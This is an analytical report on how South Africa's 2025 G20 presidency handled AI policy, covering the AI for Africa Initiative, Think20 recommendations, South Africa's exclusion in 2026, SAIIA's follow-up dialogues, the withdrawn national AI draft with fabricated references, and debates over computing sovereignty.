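The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform through which the G20, the African Union and other organisations can cooperate on AI. The African Union developed it with the South African presidency and aligned it with its own AI strategy and data policy framework. The foreign ministry's list, hosted by the G20 Research Group, gives it specific targets:

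- training for 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff
- support for 2,000 teachers and students and 30 education policymakers from 15 African countries
- a pan-African incubator for 1,500 researchers developing AI

These are the most concrete numbers on AI in the presidency, but the leaders did not include them in the declaration. The list has no deadline or budget for them, and no target for computing power, although that is the first of the "building blocks" the leaders name.

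In their declaration, the leaders encourage "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" to the AI initiative, a phrase they took unchanged from the chair's statement. No member has to contribute, and the declaration assigns the initiative no fund or time period. By contrast, the G20's Compact with Africa, which is meant to attract private investment, has a fund managed by the World Bank, and South Africa offered dedicated resources until 2030 for a framework on Africa in the finance track.

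The TPAF is smaller in scope. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, runs this service to help officials draw up an AI roadmap for their own country. The service covers five policy areas, ranging from infrastructure to innovation. Because UNESCO is an established organisation, the TPAF depends less on new promises from G20 members.

### The five recommendations

The digital task force made five recommendations in T20 South Africa's *Final T20 SA Communique November 2025* (2025). The table compares them with the whole Leaders' Declaration and the digital ministers' text, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025). "Echoed" means that the official text covers the same subject but does not include what the task force asked for.

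| Recommendation | Digital ministers' chair's statement | Leaders' Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Fund digital statistics | Echoed: supports evidence-based policy and more detailed data, with no funding for statistics | Absent |
| Develop integrated data governance frameworks | Echoed: encourages frameworks, mainly to open up data for AI | Echoed: one item in a list |
| Take a "people-first" approach to DPI and emerging technologies | Adopted in general terms, without offline, multilingual or assisted services | Echoed: DPI can respond to the needs of local communities |
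| Strengthen protections for platform workers | Absent | Absent: labour rights in general only |
| Harmonise the governance of digital currencies | Absent | Echoed: supports existing global rules on crypto-assets and stablecoins |

The leaders adopted none of the five recommendations as the task force had framed them. The only one classed as "adopted" appears in a chair's statement, which carries only South Africa's authority, and the presidency had already planned guidelines on governing digital public infrastructure in its first note.

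The result on statistics is the most surprising, because the request was precise and uncontroversial, and the presidency had complained about the same gap and planned a workshop on the subject. But of the five recommendations, this was the only one that directly called on the G20 to find money.

The official texts and the advice on data governance differ in purpose as well as strength. In their statement, the digital ministers encouraged governments to set up data pools and companies to share datasets, so that small firms and researchers can build AI. The task force also wanted local innovation but put more emphasis on who controls the data and who profits from it.

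The similarity to the task force's advice on digital currencies is probably a coincidence. The leaders encouraged countries to apply rules that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had already drawn up. They did not mention central bank digital currencies or the task force's aim of reducing dependence on Big Tech.

### How much came from Think20

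Better evidence of influence would be a Think20 request that the presidency had not planned and the G20 then included. Compute does not qualify, because it was in the presidency's note and the digital task force did not ask for it. A Think20 policy brief called for compute, but so did many others. The AI for Africa Initiative does not qualify either, because it came from the African Union and the presidency.

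The environmental cost of AI is the best candidate for Think20 influence on the G20. The presidency's first note does not discuss it. By September, the digital working group had renamed its AI priority, dropping "just" and adding "trustworthy" and "sustainable", and the G20 chair's statement encouraged efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact. The task force had wanted accountability for the growing energy demand of concentrated AI markets, but T20 South Africa left this out of the short version it gave the G20 in June. Research ICT Africa also says it and other official partners helped South Africa put the energy and water use of data centres on the agenda, which would explain the change without Think20.

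Think20's influence is hard to isolate mainly because Research ICT Africa also advised the host government directly. Alison Gillwald, who co-chaired Think20's digital task force, also led Research ICT Africa's year of work as a "knowledge partner", an official adviser, to the communications ministry. Research ICT Africa wrote issue papers and ran workshops on all four digital priorities. With the African Union and the UN's technology office, it produced the paper on data governance priorities that the AI Task Force's annex drew on. Its ideas therefore had a much more direct route to the negotiators than a think-tank communiqué offered. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's development research agency paid for this work, so two other G20 governments helped fund advice to the host.

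The institute has an interest in describing its role as important. For example, it calls itself the only African knowledge partner, but the digital ministers also thanked the University of Pretoria and the African Development Bank in their statement. The institute writes that South Africa's agenda "powerfully addressed" calls from Think20 and from the labour and media groups. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that those calls changed the agenda, and the institute itself says key members did not support the agenda.

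The official acknowledgements fit the same pattern. The AI Task Force's statement links the knowledge partners to particular documents, such as the data governance paper and a UNESCO toolkit. Its only acknowledgement covering Think20 is a general line valuing the "constructive role" of engagement groups in taking up AI issues. The digital ministers thank Think20 in a list, and the leaders welcome the integration of the engagement groups' work without naming any of the groups.

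SAIIA is not among the knowledge partners named in either AI text. The declaration's clearest acknowledgement of SAIIA is in paragraph 117, where the G20 leaders thank the knowledge partners of the presidency's G20@20 review. SAIIA was one of these partners, but the review was about how the G20 works.

### Two assessments of the result

The South African government counts AI among the presidency's successes. Its foreign ministry presents the AI for Africa Initiative as a key deliverable, alongside the TPAF. The best figure in support of this view is Ramburuth and colleagues' count of how often the leaders mentioned Africa, which rose from 14 times in Rio de Janeiro to 52 in Johannesburg a year later. Some of those mentions are in the section on AI, which has a paragraph on African computing power, skills and data.

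But the same analysis shows why such counts are weak evidence. Mentions of debt rose from 10 to 28 between the two declarations, but the leaders made no new commitments on debt relief. Uses of "voluntary" rose from 8 to 27. The analysis quotes SAIIA's Daniel Bradlow, who called the declaration an "extreme example" of a diplomatic text without commitments that anyone can hold states to.

Ramburuth and colleagues conclude that the text on AI is "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". They approve of the leaders' support for including developing countries in AI governance and for the role of the UN, because the biggest producers of AI currently dominate the subject. But they think the leaders weakened that support by placing the UN "alongside other relevant existing fora", which lets a powerful country take the matter to another forum.

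The Institute for Economic Justice was an official resource partner to South Africa's sherpa team and sat in on negotiations. That role gave it a reason to judge the result favourably, and in its analysis it called the adoption of the declaration a "massive diplomatic success". Its criticism of the AI text therefore deserves some weight, although it describes itself as an activist think tank and wanted a more redistributive result than the G20 was likely to agree on.

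The institute goes too far when it says the leaders failed to keep Rio's language on bridging the digital divide. That may be true of the AI section, but in paragraph 108 the leaders reaffirm earlier promises to bridge digital divides, including the goal of halving the digital gap between men and women by 2030. The institute also says the leaders dropped Rio's language on including workers meaningfully, and nothing elsewhere in the declaration makes up for that omission. In paragraph 37 the leaders support labour rights in general but do not connect them to AI or digital platforms.

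## The AI for Africa Initiative and SAIIA's work after the summit

When the Johannesburg summit ended, the AI for Africa Initiative and UNESCO's policy advice service, the TPAF, were new and had produced little. Their organisers promised more. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* reported that UNESCO would roll out resources for the TPAF and that those who joined the Initiative could share computing power, training capacity and datasets. The news site iAfrica reported similar promises, with timelines and operational details still to come. As the presidency changed hands, RegTech Africa, another news site, asked who would fund and coordinate the Initiative and how soon it would give startups and universities computing power.

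### The two initiatives a year later

Those questions still have no clear public answer. General web searches turn up no host institution for the Initiative, no money pledged or paid, no completed training or new computing power, and no list of countries that the TPAF has helped. Neither scheme appears in SAIIA's reports on its 2026 G20 dialogues or in the African Union's statement on its G20 retreat in April. The African Union and UNESCO may have details on their own websites, and advice to a ministry often gets no publicity, so these gaps do not show that nothing has happened.

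The TPAF probably has a better chance of surviving than the Initiative because UNESCO backs it. The Initiative needs a country or company to be the first to share spare computing power, but whoever goes first gains little, and others have little reason to join a platform that has nothing to share.

Funders have announced other schemes for AI in Africa. The largest is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN's development programme launched at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. It aims to raise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The scheme was still in preparation in October, when UNDP (2026) reported that its delegation had visited the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery". Whitehead (2026)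 reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that it is due to start in five countries.

Some governments made their own pledges around the Johannesburg summit. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion "AI for Development" initiative there (Werner, 2025, *UAE Announces $1 Billion 'AI for Development' Initiative at G20 Summit*). The UK government announced an African hub for AI safety at the University of Cape Town and £1 million to test which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. Funders may prefer schemes in which they choose the projects, which would leave a voluntary G20 platform with little money to distribute.

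### South Africa's exclusion in 2026

As the previous G20 president, South Africa would normally have spent 2026 in the group's troika, where it could have pressed for its AI work to continue. But the United States did not invite it. President Donald Trump announced the decision within days of the Johannesburg summit, citing the alleged mistreatment of white Afrikaners, which South Africa denies. The G20 has no charter, so South Africa had no formal rule to appeal to.

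SAIIA staff discussed the exclusion in the media. Gustavo de Carvalho, acting head of the institute's African governance programme, talked about what it meant for the G20's credibility in a July interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa, listed as SAIIA's *Exposing G20's Credibility on Global South Countries* (2026). Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, SAIIA's chief executive, spoke to the radio station Cape Talk on 17 November about its consequences for South Africa's international standing and how geopolitical tensions were shaping the G20's agenda. SAIIA's *South Africa's Exclusion from the G20* (2026), a summary of that interview, calls the exclusion from December's summit and ministerial meetings "unprecedented" but doesn't mention AI.

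The African Union lists the US presidency's priorities for 2026 as economic growth, deregulation, energy abundance, trade and innovation. AI could come under innovation, but an emphasis on deregulation leaves little room for the rights-based rules that Think20's digital task force wanted. The leaders' summit is due in December 2026, so a US-led text on AI is still possible, though South Africa will have no part in negotiating it.

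The United States has also pursued AI cooperation outside the G20 through Pax Silica, a coalition covering chips, computing power and critical minerals. A commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership as conditional on geopolitical alignment. *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the pact had 24 signatories by August, none of them African. Their absence matters more to African access to computing power than a phrase in a G20 declaration, because coalition members make many of the chips.

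South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has rejected the idea that his country must align with Washington or Beijing, as the same journalist reported in *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (2026). But in July South Africa became one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body in Shanghai that China initiated and the United States stayed out of. Membership makes South Africa's neutrality look somewhat one-sided, though it doesn't amount to an alliance with China.

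### Whether the African Union can take over

The African Union has a permanent seat and developed the AI for Africa Initiative, so it is the obvious candidate to continue the work. It objected to South Africa's exclusion through diplomatic channels but did not withdraw in protest. At the April retreat in Equatorial Guinea, its G20 sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, warned that the exclusion could undermine the G20's inclusive, consensus-based approach. She also wanted Africa to get as much as it could from the US presidency before "regular order" returned under Britain in 2027.

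AI is not an obvious part of that plan. When the African Union joined the G20, its assembly set six priorities for the first three years:

- faster progress on Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan
- reform of the international financial institutions
- more agricultural output
- a just energy transition
- trade and investment for the continental free trade area
- better credit ratings, along with investment in vaccines and pandemic response

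Digital policy isn't among the six priorities that the assembly approved. At the retreat, a senior official, Fathallah Sijilmassi, did name digital transformation among the priorities that the African Union should defend. But officials with limited time in a G20 meeting will probably start with the six approved priorities.

Continuity is also a problem for the African Union. The country that chairs it represents it at leaders' summits, and the chair moved from Angola to Burundi in 2026. The chairs of its specialised committees lead its delegations to most ministerial meetings. South Africa had a foreign ministry with years of G20 experience and advisers such as Research ICT Africa, whereas the African Union has to coordinate 55 member states and hand its work to a new team every year.

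### SAIIA's dialogues on keeping Africa's voice

SAIIA continued to hold meetings after the G20 presidency changed hands. It has led five dialogues on the G20 since 2025 with AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. The March 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa brought together African Union officials, diplomats and development partners, and the economist Jayati Ghosh was among the speakers, according to SAIIA (2026).

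Goodwill Kachingwe, SAIIA's G20 coordinator, compiled the conclusions of that meeting and an earlier one in Dakar in a report, *Empowering Africa's Voice Within the G20* (Kachingwe, 2026). Its first insight is that "presence is not power": a seat for the African Union brings influence only if African governments coordinate and build coalitions. Kachingwe recommends that they choose two or three main requests each year and repeat them at the G20, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN. Kachingwe also advises African officials to approach each new presidency before it sets its agenda, and to brief their ambassadors in the host's capital. The report further recommends that the African Union set up its own channels for think tanks, businesses, women and young people, modelled on the G20's engagement groups. These would give African researchers access to their own negotiators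 that no G20 host could block.

The advice to choose only two or three requests is sensible, but it makes AI policy less likely to be one of them. Kachingwe calls the cost of capital Africa's central economic constraint, and most of the detailed recommendations concern debt, credit ratings, tax, climate and minerals. AI appears once, as a tool for a proposed knowledge hub that would track G20 pledges. To be chosen, AI policy would have to displace an issue with stronger backing from finance ministries.

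The fifth dialogue took place in Pretoria on 18 June 2026, a week later than SAIIA first planned. African ambassadors, think tanks and development partners attended, along with officials from the African Union Commission and South Africa's foreign ministry. Sidiropoulos and Bartholomew Armah, an economist at AUDA-NEPAD, opened the dialogue. The speakers included Ibrahim Mayaki, a former prime minister of Niger; Richard Ponzio of the Stimson Center, a US think tank; and Kamal Ramburuth of the Institute for Economic Justice, who had co-written the analysis that called the leaders' text on AI weak.

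The foreign ministry's G20 coordinator, Masotsha Mnguni, presented the results of South Africa's presidency. According to SAIIA (2026), the "landmark outcomes" he highlighted were a framework on critical minerals, a panel of experts on Africa and an international panel on inequality. The AI for Africa Initiative is not among them, although the ministry had presented it as a key deliverable a few months earlier. SAIIA's account does not mention AI at all, but it is a summary, and Mnguni may have mentioned the initiative in passing. The draft programme, SAIIA's *Beyond South Africa's G20* (2026), has a session on what US priorities offer Africa but no item on AI.

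The participants wanted Africa to present itself as an investment partner instead of a recipient of aid. They agreed on the need for a focused set of priorities, early contact with the British presidency and better records of what the G20 has promised. Patrick Olomo of the African Union Commission said the union's G20 coordination mechanism was fully operational and met regularly with advisers, which addresses one of the main gaps identified in Kachingwe's report.

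Olomo also presented the Africa Engagement Framework, which is meant to keep African priorities before the G20 until 2030. Kachingwe notes that incoming presidencies can ignore it. The framework belongs to the finance track, and its five pillars cover subjects such as public finances, infrastructure and the cost of capital, though SAIIA's two accounts of them differ slightly. The best-organised part of South Africa's legacy therefore does not cover AI policy, although a government could conceivably count a data centre as infrastructure.

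### The withdrawn AI policy

South Africa was meanwhile drafting a national AI policy, the sort of policy that the TPAF was set up to help governments write. In April 2026, weeks after the cabinet had approved the draft, Malatsi withdrew it because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. His department had used generative AI to help write the draft and hadn't checked the results.

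The draft had proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harm caused by AI. It also treated dependence on US technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, as drafts in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had, according to iAfrica. Because some references were false, readers could no longer trust the evidence for these positions, though the positions themselves were not necessarily wrong.

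The withdrawal had lasting effects. In August, McLeod (2026) noted in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* that the World Bank had left South Africa out of its list of economies with a national AI strategy. That month Prosus (2026), a technology investor with a commercial interest in the rules, praised the government for putting its policy framework before an independent expert panel before drafting, but also urged it to hurry. The scandal was still part of the South African debate in December, when Moloto (2026) discussed it in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* in the Mail & Guardian.

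### SAIIA's argument about who owns the machines

SAIIA's fullest treatment of AI after the summit, the opinion piece *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), begins with this episode. SAIIA published it in August, and a version appeared in the newspaper Business Day. The institute attributes the views to the author, who is not named in the text, so they are not an official SAIIA position. The same month, the institute's academic journal published a special issue on digital technology and peace in Africa, with articles on election fact-checking, surveillance and African choices between the United States and China. The issue had three guest editors, according to SAIIA's *SAJIA Special Issue Vol. 33.2* (2026).

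According to the opinion piece, much of the draft policy is sound, and the government should treat its withdrawal as a lesson that "leadership abroad depends on capability at home". South Africa had argued in the G20 that developing countries should help write the rules on AI, yet it has little of the infrastructure that AI runs on.

The author then argues more broadly that whoever owns the machines sets the terms on which everyone else uses them. A country can pass a data protection law and publish an AI strategy while foreign companies still control the models, the chips and the prices. Africa hosts about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, most of which is used to run AI models rather than train them, while the United States and China host roughly 86%. The owner of a data centre can raise prices or cut off a customer, and a government can restrict chip exports, as the United States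 has done.

The author also explains why some apparent solutions don't go far enough. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. Washington can't switch off a downloaded model, but running one still requires chips from some supplier. Cassava Technologies is building an "AI factory" in Africa with hardware from Nvidia, the US chip company, which is also a Cassava shareholder. Electricity is another limit. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

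The author's proposed answer is for BRICS countries to pool resources. They are unlikely to agree on common rules, in the author's view, because they deliberately regulate AI differently, but they could bargain together for chips and direct money from their New Development Bank towards shared computing power. ORF America's *Bridging the AI Divide* also proposes a BRICS computing hub. Belli (2025) supports the point about bargaining in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, arguing that the group's enlargement has made its laws more varied but strengthened its position in international forums.

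This argument centres on computing power, which Think20's digital task force had not mentioned. But the author goes too far in calling pooled resources the only credible way to build sovereignty. China owns most of what BRICS could pool, so the other members might come to depend on Chinese companies instead of US ones. The author concedes that none of the recent declarations and new organisations has added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

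A more serious objection is that governments can set terms without owning the machines. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, told the news outlet Rest of World, in comments that iAfrica carried, that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". She thinks it can mean control over sensitive data, better rules for public procurement, and investment in local skills and infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* argues that a government buying AI services can require suppliers to meet minimum terms, such as running open models locally under South African data rules. Every investment that goes ahead before such terms exist makes them harder to impose.

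The European Union shows that this can work. It has far less data centre capacity than the United States or China, yet foreign companies that sell AI there must follow its AI Act. Its power comes from the size of its market. South Africa's market is much smaller, so the European example is partly an argument for African governments to buy together. It fits the author's call for collective bargaining better than it fits the claim that authority follows ownership.

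The draft policy is also a poor example of the problem. Officials didn't check the fabricated references, and could have made the same mistake with a model running on South African chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a more moderate position on ownership. It accepts that some dependence is inevitable and recommends that Global South countries pool resources to get more from what they have. The opinion piece ends close to that view. Its author wants countries to choose where sovereignty matters most, and suggests that South Africa start with a state-owned supercomputing centre that it already shares with its neighbours.
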